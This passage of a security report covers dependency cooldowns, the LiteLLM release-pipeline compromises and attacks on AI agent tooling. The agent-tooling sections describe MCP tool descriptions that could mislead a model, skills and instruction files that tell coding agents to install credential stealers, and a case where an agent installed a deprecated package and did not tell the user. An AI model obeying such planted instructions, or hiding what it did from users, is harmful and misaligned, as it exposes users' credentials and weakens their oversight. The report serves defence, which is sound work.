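Another way to block malicious packages is to check each package against a list of known malware before installing it. Socket sells a tool for this, and the monitoring vendor Datadog offers a free one. These tools work only after someone has identified the malware, which took half an hour in the TanStack case. They would not have protected Grafana Labs' build machines, which installed the malware before anyone had identified it.

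### What a three-day cooldown would have avoided

A cooldown works against both kinds of malware because it keeps the package off the machine. The table applies a three-day wait to the May releases, with all times in UTC. The exposure for TanStack is based on the assumption that npm removed the last file by midnight in California, the latest reasonable reading of "that evening".

| Malicious releases | Published | Exposure | Earliest installation after three days |
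|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, npm | 11 May, 19:20 to 19:26 | Under 12 hours | 14 May, 19:20 |
| Mistral, npm | 11 May, 22:45 | 3 hours 8 minutes | 14 May, 22:45 |
| Mistral, PyPI | 12 May, 00:05 | Under 4 hours | 15 May, 00:05 |

A one-day cooldown would have avoided all three attacks, and a three-day cooldown would have done so with at least 60 hours to spare. Two earlier npm attacks followed the same pattern. Researchers found the malicious axios versions about three hours after release, and the packages in the s1ngularity attack were available for about four hours, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). Datadog also found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

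William Woodruff, who made an early case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. A 14-day wait would have prevented nine. Ten hand-picked attacks can't establish a rate, and they give little basis for choosing between a three-day and a seven-day wait. The benefit of a longer wait depends on how often malware remains available after the first few days, and nobody seems to have measured that well.

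The essay *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that these figures reflect a time when most people did not wait. If everyone waited three days, the malware might go unnoticed until day four. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* similarly objects that those who wait rely on others to get infected first, and proposes that registries hold every release in a public queue instead. Such a queue would also alert maintainers to releases they had not made, so Mistral's developers might have spotted version 2.4.6 in time.

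The May attack partly answers the objection. Researchers and security firms that inspect new releases professionally raised the alarm, and they would keep inspecting releases even if every customer waited. But the TanStack malware was unusually easy to notice. An attacker who knows that targets wait three days can write code that stays inactive for four, and Datadog expects some attackers to do this. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that age is a weak substitute for evidence about a package. The point is fair, although Sonatype sells package analysis and so has an interest in that conclusion. A cooldown reduces the risk from hijacked releases that others catch quickly, which include most of the well-documented ones.

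### Setting the wait and checking that it works

The retailer's chat page uses npm, and its Python agent might use the package manager uv. A three-day wait takes one line for each:

```
# .npmrc
min-release-age=3

# uv.toml
exclude-newer = "3 days"
```

The name and unit of the cooldown setting differ from tool to tool. pnpm uses minutes, so three days is 4320. The survey *package managers need to cool down* (2026) found at least fourteen names for the setting, and mistakes are easy to miss. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a popular project that had written "default: 4" where Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, expected "default-days: 4", so its updates were not delayed. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions a compromise in which an old version of pnpm had ignored the setting. npm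 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error when they find a setting they don't recognise. A simple test is to request a package version released that morning and confirm that the installation fails.

Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, about 9%, had turned on its cooldown by the end of April 2026, and none had abandoned it. Of the general delays that projects set, 64% were seven days. This may reflect tool defaults more than the projects' own judgement, since many added the cooldown after a warning from a checking tool, and one such tool, zizmor, has a default of seven days.

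In July, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing an update to a new release, unless users had chosen a different wait. This doesn't cover developers who run an install command themselves, because they get whatever version the package manager allows. The retailer therefore needs to set a wait in both Dependabot and the package manager.

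### FutureSearch and the cost of staying behind

Waiting to update also delays fixes. *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes what this cost FutureSearch, a company that runs research agents for paying users. The company sends its model requests through LiteLLM and labels each one so that its billing system can charge the right customer.

On 4 June 2026, FutureSearch upgraded from LiteLLM 1.80.5 to 1.83.14 to get an unrelated fix. Its tests passed, but the 1.83 line had gained a security feature that removed customers' labels from requests unless an administrator allowed them. The requests still worked and the model providers still charged FutureSearch, but its own billing system found no labelled costs and charged nobody for six and a half days. All the company's cost alarms were set to detect spending that was too high, and an engineer found the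 problem by accident when a dashboard showed zero.

In the 24 hours before the discovery, LiteLLM handled 74,636 requests that cost $1,507.95. If that day was typical, the whole episode cost roughly $10,000 in model fees, which FutureSearch decided not to recover from its customers.

LiteLLM's developers had removed the feature from their main code on 12 May, more than three weeks before the upgrade, but had not made the same change in the 1.83 line. FutureSearch picked this older line partly out of habit. One of its engineers had been the first to flag the malicious LiteLLM release in March, and since then the company had tended to stay a release or two behind.

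Caution was only part of the cause. FutureSearch blames several things, including its own alarms and the way LiteLLM introduced the change. A three-day or seven-day cooldown would probably not have caused the problem, because the correction had existed for longer than that. The habit of staying on older versions had no end date, so nobody had a reason to look at the newer release. A cooldown should therefore come with a routine for installing updates once the wait is over. A cooldown also doesn't replace tests of the most important business functions, such as whether a refund request reaches the right account.

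### Letting urgent fixes through

Exemptions from a cooldown usually rely on security advisories. Dependabot skips its cooldown when it proposes an update that fixes a known flaw, and it tells pnpm and Yarn to skip theirs for that update too. Hex, the Elixir package manager, lifts the wait for a package if the version in the lock file has an advisory against it or if the maintainers have withdrawn that version. This also helps a team that has already installed a hijacked release, because a strict cooldown would delay the clean replacement, which is also a new release.

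An exemption of this kind starts only when the advisory appears, and the fix may come much earlier. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), on packages in the Java registry Maven, found that projects usually miss this early period because they update on their own routine. LiteLLM, for example, fixed its failed key check in version 1.84.0, and FutureSearch was already running the later 1.86.4 on 10 June, 20 days before Wiz disclosed the flaw. A retailer that installed every update after three days would have had the fix before the disclosure, whereas one that waited for an advisory would have started updating on 30 June, the same day attackers started work on the flaw.

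The exemption matters most when a fix is released at the same time as the vulnerability is disclosed and the affected system is exposed to the internet. Three days is then a long time to leave an AI gateway unpatched. *YUL* (2026) points out that cooldowns also lengthen the time a project spends on outdated packages, which coding agents sometimes choose in the first place.

Exempting one version of a package from the waiting period is safer than exempting the whole package. Several tools keep a list of packages that are always exempt, and a team that adds LiteLLM during an emergency may forget to remove it. The next hijacked LiteLLM release would then be installed without a wait. The design of Cargo, the package manager for Rust, avoids such a list. The developer requests one exact version, and Cargo records the choice in the lock file.

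An attacker can also call a malicious release an urgent security fix. Before the retailer skips the wait, a second person should confirm that an advisory names the version, that the project's repository has a matching tag, and that the release run succeeded. Mistral's 2.4.6 had no tag or run, and both TanStack runs had failed, so this check would have caught all of the working malware from May. The check takes about ten minutes. A more careful attacker could get a release past it, so the retailer should first install the exempted version on a test machine that holds no real credentials and run the refund tests there.

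## Protecting the pipeline that publishes releases

The retailer can delay a new release, look for its tag and test it on an isolated machine, but only the supplier can keep an attacker from publishing a malicious one. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the retailer's AI gateway, in March and October 2026. The supplier rebuilt its release pipeline between the two attacks, so they are the closest thing available to a before-and-after test of pipeline controls. The test is rough because it covers only one company and the October attacker got in by a different route, so a control that did nothing in October might still have stopped a repeat of the March attack.

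### From a security scanner to a stolen PyPI token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy automatically. On 19 March, attackers took over Trivy's releases. They could get in because Aqua had earlier replaced some of its credentials but not all.

According to *LiteLLM Compromised*, a guide by LiteLLM's competitor Future AGI, the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions to code that stole credentials. A tag is only a label that can be moved to different code, so projects that had pinned the add-on to one of those tags instead of a commit hash got the malicious code.

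JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* reports that a script in LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner, without pinning a version or checking the file's hash. The malicious scanner therefore ran inside the pipeline and could read its environment variables, including the token for publishing to PyPI. The scanner did not need that token and could read it only because LiteLLM had not separated scanning from publishing.

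Trend Micro attributes the attack to a group known as TeamPCP and describes it as part of a campaign across several software registries. LiteLLM was affected because it used a common scanner, as many ordinary projects do, not because the campaign targeted AI software in particular.

On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, bypassing LiteLLM's release steps. If the malicious scanner had disappeared by the end of 19 March, as Future AGI's times suggest, they had by then held a working token for more than four days. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's main public code, so the packages did not match their supposed source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing tool, treats such a mismatch as a warning sign.

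### How long the March versions were available

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were live. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and reports more than 119,000 downloads.

The download count supports the longer estimate. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. At that rate, there would be at most about 80,000 malicious downloads in forty minutes, even if every install fetched a malicious version. A busy weekday could explain part of the gap between that figure and the download count, but probably not all of it. LiteLLM's advice is also cautious, warning anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 that day, more than five hours after the first upload.

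PyPI received 13 reports about the malware, the first from FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that at 13:03 an owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that attackers very likely controlled the LiteLLM author's accounts. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository, but it replaced its maintainers' credentials and appointed new maintainers.

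### Why the official Docker image escaped in March

Many companies run LiteLLM from a Docker image, a bundle that contains a program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's official image was not affected in March. The company says this is because the image's build used a fixed list of dependencies and did not take LiteLLM from PyPI. The stolen token worked only on PyPI, so the attackers could not alter the image.

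If a company built its own image that day and its build script installed LiteLLM from PyPI without pinning a version, the image would have contained the malware. Some companies could also have installed LiteLLM unknowingly, as a dependency of an agent framework or MCP server they used.

LiteLLM's Docker image was unaffected because the attackers had access to only one of the project's publishing routes. Docker users found out in October that Docker offered no general protection.

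### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for almost a week. It hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to help examine its build and publishing chain. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI versions with the matching source code and found no differences.

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, from 27 March, set out a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. A compromised scanner would then have no publishing credentials within reach. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline with these controls:

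- isolated environments for tests and scans
- separate repositories for checking the code and releasing it
- Trusted Publishing to PyPI, with no stored token
- Docker release tags that nobody can move after publication, though not yet on GitHub's container registry
- signatures on Docker images, made with a stored key

Provenance records were still only a plan at that point.

The company also brought in Veria Labs, a security firm, which audited the gateway and found a critical flaw in how it checked logins when an optional setting was on. A new bug bounty offered researchers $1,500 to $3,000 for reporting a way to compromise the supply chain, and $500 to $1,500 for a way to reach protected data without logging in, according to LiteLLM. A working publishing token for a package this popular is surely worth more than that to a criminal, but the bounty at least gave honest researchers a place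 to report one.

These changes address how the March attack worked. Isolating the scans would have kept the publishing token out of Trivy's reach. Trusted Publishing would have left no long-lived token for an attacker to keep for four days, and a direct upload would have lacked the usual evidence of origin. LiteLLM then went almost seven months without another known malicious release. This is weak evidence that the controls worked, because nobody outside the company knows whether anyone attacked the pipeline in that time.

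### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account of the October attack. The attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub.

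The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit hides a key without disabling it, so anyone who has already copied the key can keep using it. GitHub may also keep the old commit reachable for people who know its hash.

An attacker used the master key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The agent platform contained the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. An agent needs only limited rights for this, such as permission to create a branch and open a proposal in a few repositories. But this token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker full control of every repository.

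GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions. That safeguard did not help because the token came from GitHub's command-line tool. Such tokens count as having passed two-factor login and can skip the extra confirmation.

The attacker next added automated jobs to internal repositories to collect any credentials the jobs could read. The jobs collected tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights and for other internal systems. The attacker was mainly looking for keys to AI providers' services. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026), written for the security vendor Socket, dates such jobs to 11 days before the malicious release, which matches Wang's date of 10 October. LiteLLM therefore had 11 days in which an alert about unfamiliar jobs could have exposed the attacker.

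### How the attacker published version 1.107.0

LiteLLM made its releases from a separate repository called the project releaser. In the October attack, the attacker tried to change this repository so that it would fetch the package from a malicious one. The change needed approval, and strict rules on who could approve it prevented the attacker from getting it through. This was the only control that clearly worked during the attack.

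The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change without approval. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. On 21 October, the pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the credential stealer and the backdoor both ran every time Python started.

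LiteLLM initially gave a different account. In its incident post of 21 October, the company stressed that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, relays the company's early belief that the GitHub token came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Wang's account replaced that explanation on 23 October, and the company left the old text online with a correction, which is good practice. The claim that the controls were independent also seems weak given the later account, because the attacker used one credential, the owner's token, both to get the engineers' tokens and to disable the repository's rules.

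### Time to removal in October

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC (1 hour 44 minutes), and the infected Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC (2 hours 34 minutes). *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the same removal times in German time.

LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00, more than halfway through the package's exposure on PyPI, and got the package frozen in less than half an hour. Withdrawing the Docker images took almost an hour longer. It was about six in the morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. If the person who handled PyPI had also been able to withdraw the images, the Docker exposure could have been more than a third shorter.

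The infected images also had the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM routinely moves those tags to newer images, so a server set to fetch "latest" would have received the malware without anyone choosing version 1.107.0. Customers who used the private enterprise registry were not affected.

The security firm Wiz estimated that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is well below the March count, but a shorter time on PyPI would explain some of the difference whether or not users had become more careful. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both attacks.

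### How each control fared in October

The table covers the controls from March, together with the approval of each release by a special account.

| Control | Result in October | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests and scans | Irrelevant | The attacker did not enter through a test or scanning tool |
| Separate release repository | Bypassed | The owner's token disabled its rules |
| Trusted Publishing | Bypassed | The attacker ran the pipeline that PyPI trusted |
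| Docker release tags that cannot move | Irrelevant | 1.107.0 was a new version, and "latest" is supposed to move |
| Signed Docker images | Bypassed | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Provenance records | Probably absent | LiteLLM had only planned them in March |
| Outside audit | Irrelevant | Veria Labs examined the gateway, not the release pipeline |
| Bug bounty | Irrelevant | LiteLLM already knew about the exposed key |
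| Approval from an account tied to an office device | Relaxed | LiteLLM had let any two engineers release a version |

Provenance records would probably have made little difference, as in the TanStack attack. They could have helped only if they named the repository the pipeline fetched the code from and users knew which repository to expect.

LiteLLM's March plan for auditing releases was meant to protect users even if someone stole its publishing credentials. The plan makes sense against a thief who uploads from outside the pipeline, as happened in March, but it offers much less protection against someone who controls the pipeline itself.

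The company's certifications did not reveal the problem either. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. By then, the master key had been public for more than three months, and it still worked. The report may have been accurate about everything it covered, since such audits rely on samples and an experimental agent system could easily fall outside them. Buyers should read the scope of such a report before treating it as evidence about a release pipeline.

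### The approval rule that LiteLLM had just loosened

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start each LiteLLM release, and an account locked to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release together. It wanted to publish more often for a while and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker already had enough stolen tokens to act as two people.

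Wang is probably right that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule anyway. On GitHub, an administrator can change which accounts must approve a release. PyPI recommends such approvals and lets a project require a protected release environment on GitHub, but the list of approvers is still kept on GitHub. An attacker with an owner's token could have replaced the office account with a stolen one.

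The stricter rule might still have had some value as an alarm. The attacker first tried to get the change approved in the usual way, and Wang thinks the attacker used separate tokens to keep suspicious entries out of the audit log. Removing the office account would have added another such entry. However, the attacker had already made a conspicuous change by disabling the release repository's rules, and LiteLLM still learned of the attack only after publication. Another log entry would therefore have helped only if it had alerted somebody.

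Loosening the rule therefore made the attack easier and quieter, but the owner's power to override everything mattered more. The choice of replacement is harder to excuse. A rule that any two engineers can satisfy is supposed to require two people to agree, but GitHub checked only for two tokens, and the attacker had collected the engineers' tokens in the same way. Unlike a token, a physical device can't be copied by reading a file.

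LiteLLM could have made the device harder to override by keeping the signing key on it, so that the owner's token alone could not produce a valid signature. PyPI would still have accepted the package because it does not require that signature. Only users who verified their Docker images would have benefited, and the interviews on software signing suggest that few users do this.

### What changed after October, and whether it addresses the cause

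LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure the attacker had not touched. It also began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside services, including those it had no reason to think were stolen.

On 30 October, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which covers why the March hardening did not prevent the second attack, what failed, and what the company has changed or promised to change. The table gives an assessment of each measure that has its own date in the company's posts and notices.

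| Change | Date | Does it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of all tokens | Under way by 23 October | Yes, for keys that existed then |
| New key for signing Docker images | 23 October | No, but it protects users if the attacker copied the old key |
| Private registry for severe security fixes | Announced 27 October, open 12 November | No |
| New release schedule and trial of a long-term version | 2 November | Possibly, if it reduces pressure to rush releases |
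| Keyless signing | 15 November | No, although it removes a stored key |
| Code review by Trail of Bits | Finished by 23 November | No |

Revoking everything dealt with the immediate cause, because the old master key and any other forgotten keys should now be useless. It does not ensure that the company will revoke the next key it exposes. In May, LiteLLM also had a list of keys to revoke, but it had no check that someone had revoked them all.

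The new signing key creates some work for users. In March, LiteLLM advised them to verify Docker images with a key from one fixed commit, which protects against a swapped key. If a user's script still contains that key, later images will fail the check, while a leftover copy of the malicious image will pass. The retailer should replace the old key and block version 1.107.0 by name.

Since version 1.111.0-dev.3, LiteLLM has signed its images through Sigstore, without a stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the verification instructions for the release of 4 December. Users are to check that the signing identity is a release workflow on the main branch of the project releaser repository. The attacker altered this repository in October, and someone who took control of it again could produce images that pass the check. With keyless signing, however, the company could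 watch Sigstore's public log for releases it did not plan.

The private registry addresses a different problem, that attackers learn about flaws from public fixes. LiteLLM (2026) announced that registry users would be the first to get fixes for the most severe flaws. This might have helped with the failed key check that attackers exploited over the summer. But other users will get those fixes later, and the registry does not affect who can publish a release. The Trail of Bits project, run with OpenAI, also looked for flaws in LiteLLM's code. Both measures are worth having, but neither would have stopped the October attacker.

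The March changes had the same weakness, because they closed the route the attacker had just used but left the pipeline's administrators with as much power as before. To address the October cause, LiteLLM would have to ensure that one person's credential cannot disable the release rules unnoticed, and that automated systems never hold such a credential. Customers should ask the company about both safeguards, because they cannot verify either from a valid signature.

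### A checklist for judging a supplier's pipeline

The retailer could ask these questions of LiteLLM or any other supplier whose releases it installs. A small customer may not get an answer to every question, in which case the answer to the first matters most.

1. Who can switch the protections off, and is one stolen token enough? The supplier should have very few owner accounts, and nobody should use them for everyday work. Rules should apply to owners as well. Since an owner can often change that setting too, any change to the rules should immediately alert several people, at least one of whom is not an owner.

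2. Which protections can the owner of the code repository not change? An approval setting on GitHub is only as strong as GitHub's administrator accounts. A signing key on a separate device, or a release that someone must confirm in another system, gives the attacker a second account to break into. Ask what the approver actually does. Touching a hardware key is better than sending a token that somebody could copy.

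3. How do temporary exceptions end? LiteLLM loosened its approval rule in the same week that an attacker needed it loosened. The supplier should record who agreed to an exception and set a date on which the old rule returns automatically.

4. Does the supplier test that an exposed key no longer works? Aqua, Grafana Labs and LiteLLM each left at least one credential active when replacing others in 2026. So did the hosting company Zeabur, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*. Zeabur missed its administrator tokens after a breach in August, and an attacker read about 3.2 million customer settings in October. Trying to log in with the old key takes a minute, and the supplier should not close the incident until the attempt fails.

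5. What can the supplier's agents and automated jobs do with their credentials? Each should have its own account, with access only to the repositories it needs and tokens that expire quickly. A good follow-up is whether any of them uses an employee's personal token. Experimental systems need the same treatment, since LiteLLM's agent platform was one.

6. Does the pipeline pin its own tools? For an open-source supplier, the retailer can read the build files and look for commit hashes instead of tags or "latest". This includes security tools. Pinning Trivy's program does not make its results stale, because the scanner downloads its list of known flaws separately. It does mean that someone has to update the program on purpose.

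7. Can an outsider match the published package to the public source? This check would probably have caught both LiteLLM attacks, because in March the packages contained code that was not in the repository, and in October the pipeline fetched its code from somewhere else. The retailer can download a release without installing it and list any files that are missing from the tagged source. Both 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 contained an added file ending in ".pth", which can make Python run code each time it starts. Compiled files are harder to compare, and LiteLLM has been rewriting parts of its gateway in Rust, a compiled language. For those, the supplier would need a build that others can repeat and get the same file.

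8. Who can withdraw a bad release at six in the morning? At least two people in different time zones should be able to do it on every registry the supplier uses, and they should practise on a harmless test release. The supplier should also alert them whenever a new version appears, so that they can recognise one that nobody planned.

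## Approving tools, skills and extensions for AI agents

The retailer's developers choose the packages in the refund agent before any customer uses it. Tools for agents often get less scrutiny than those packages. A developer adds an MCP server to a settings file, or asks a coding agent to find one, and the server may be running minutes later.

### What happens when an agent connects to an MCP server

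1. The application that runs the agent starts the server or connects to it. A local server is an ordinary program on the same machine, with the permissions of the user who runs the agent. A hosted server runs on its supplier's machines, and the application usually sends it a token that gives access to the user's account.
2. The application asks which tools the server offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it expects.
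3. The application copies this list into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The list sits beside the retailer's instructions and the customer's message.
4. When the model requests a tool, the application passes the request to the server, perhaps after asking a person. The result goes into the context too.

A server's code can steal files as soon as it runs, and its tool descriptions can mislead the model, which has no reliable way to tell a description from an instruction. If the description of the order-lookup tool gained a sentence asking for the customer's home address in every request, the model might well supply it, and the server's owner would collect addresses without breaking into anything. Under the protocol's specification, developers should treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but developers still have to decide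 which servers to trust.

Text can also lead an agent to install harmful code. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports a case that Forever Security published on 22 October. A text file in a Downloads folder contained instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package.

Approval can also go out of date. A supplier can change a hosted tool's code or descriptions without altering anything on the retailer's machines. Local servers can change too. Many settings files start a server with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. If the file doesn't name a version, npx may fetch a newer one than the team approved.

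### Fake MCP servers that ran before any approval prompt

On 26 November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub that posed as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy a server from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. The harmful code started with the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, it fetched its payload about 18 seconds after launch, before the agent had called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late.

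The payload stole passwords and other data, and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February. That total is a poor measure of what the fake servers earned, because Apiiro counted money entering the wallets rather than victims' losses. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the same operation also used trading bots and other bait, and had 36 live repositories in all.

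Apiiro published no victim count. The attackers didn't use npm or PyPI, so no package registry scanned the servers or counted their downloads. The signs of popularity on GitHub were mostly fake. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of accounts created for the purpose, and a bot had made nearly all the code changes. The fake activity put one of the operation's repositories first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried.

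### A tampered copy of a genuine extension

An extension adds features to a code editor and runs with the developer's permissions. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, the attacker began with an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks, and found more credentials in the data that the key opened. One of them eventually allowed the attacker to replace files in the marketplace's cache, which serves downloads.

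The malware did not come from Anthropic's release, and it was never on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. A developer who checked the publisher and version would have seen nothing wrong. Only comparing the file with a clean copy would have shown the change.

The copy was available for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, the copy tried to set up lasting access to the computer. This failed on most machines because the extension lacked the necessary administrator rights. It still added the attacker's login key and sent back details of the machine, so Cursor told affected users to clean up. The first notice named version 2.1.313 and the later account added 2.1.312, so a team that searched only after the first notice could have missed an infected machine.

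Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. This figure is better than a public download count because it comes from the company's own records of who requested the tampered files. It is still an upper limit on exposure, not a count of computers the attacker entered.

### Skills that turned malicious after gaining users

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a case that the security firm Zenity found on skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with several skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh three days later. At that point, their files were identical to the originals.

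On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document to seven places in the repository. It contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected credentials, and described this as the only supported way to install Paperclip. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred agents to the setup document only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. Agents commonly load skills in parts like this to save space in the model's context. A reviewer who read only the main skill files would have missed the command.

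The skills were on the site's trending list that day. They stayed available until 2 August, when Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's alert. A three-day cooldown counted from the first listing would have ended on 8 July, before the skills changed.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills were malicious for about three weeks. One attacker is a small sample, but the contrast suggests far fewer people were inspecting new skills than new packages.

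By August the skills' counters totaled more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called these 1.7 million downloads in its headline, but Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were and stresses that the total does not count unique users. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. The total is probably so large partly because people or programs were installing the whole set at once, which would add six to it each time. If that pattern held, 1.7 million would mean about 283,000 installations of the set, including repeats, automated ones and those from before 11 July.

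TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that somebody had reserved, perhaps for later attacks.

### One added line in an email tool

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the service Postmark, though Postmark had not made it. Its first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, the next version added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's author.

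Koi Security, which found the change, called this the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems*, BeyondMachines' summary of Koi's analysis, notes that the assistants could not detect the extra recipient. To the agent, each email appeared to go out as requested.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day. It based this on about 1,500 downloads a week, the only measured figure. Koi assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

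### Servers that coding agents remember from training

In all four cases, an attacker had to present a malicious tool to a user. A coding agent can also choose a bad tool without an attacker's help. For example, when a developer types "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent has to decide which package the developer means.

*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports research by Glow Labs, part of a security vendor, on how agents choose MCP servers. The researchers read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one its maintainers had abandoned. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs calls the pattern MCPhantom and found it in several agents, including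 Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The 98% figure describes where the bad names came from. It doesn't measure how often agents choose badly, because the sample contained only sessions with a deprecated server. The more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025 include downloads by automated builds and by people who chose the packages themselves.

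Glow Labs found four serious flaws in old reference servers from Anthropic. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Text on a malicious page could lead the agent to run any command on the machine, and the developer's approval for browsing covered those commands too. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaws. The daily check for known flaws would not find them, because they had no CVE numbers and npx starts such servers without adding them to the project's list of dependencies.

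Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) plausibly attributes this habit to training data, which may contain ten years of tutorials and sample code for an old tool but only six months of announcements for its replacement. Telling the agent to look the package up first does not reliably help. In one session that Glow Labs read, the agent checked npm, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

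### Names that nobody has registered yet

Models also recommend packages that do not exist. Normally the agent gets a harmless error when it tries to install one, but if an attacker has guessed the name and registered it, the agent installs the attacker's package.

In the most detailed measurement, from 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could find names worth registering by asking a model the same questions. These rates should not be applied to the agents of late 2026, because the models tested are now old and wrote code without looking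 anything up.

More recent evidence concerns names that are slightly wrong or unclaimed. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) describes an npm package called mcp-server-github, whose name resembled that of the official reference server, @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. A person or an agent that got the official name slightly wrong could easily have installed it. During installation, the package sent details of the computer to an outside address. npm now blocks install scripts by default, which would have prevented this.

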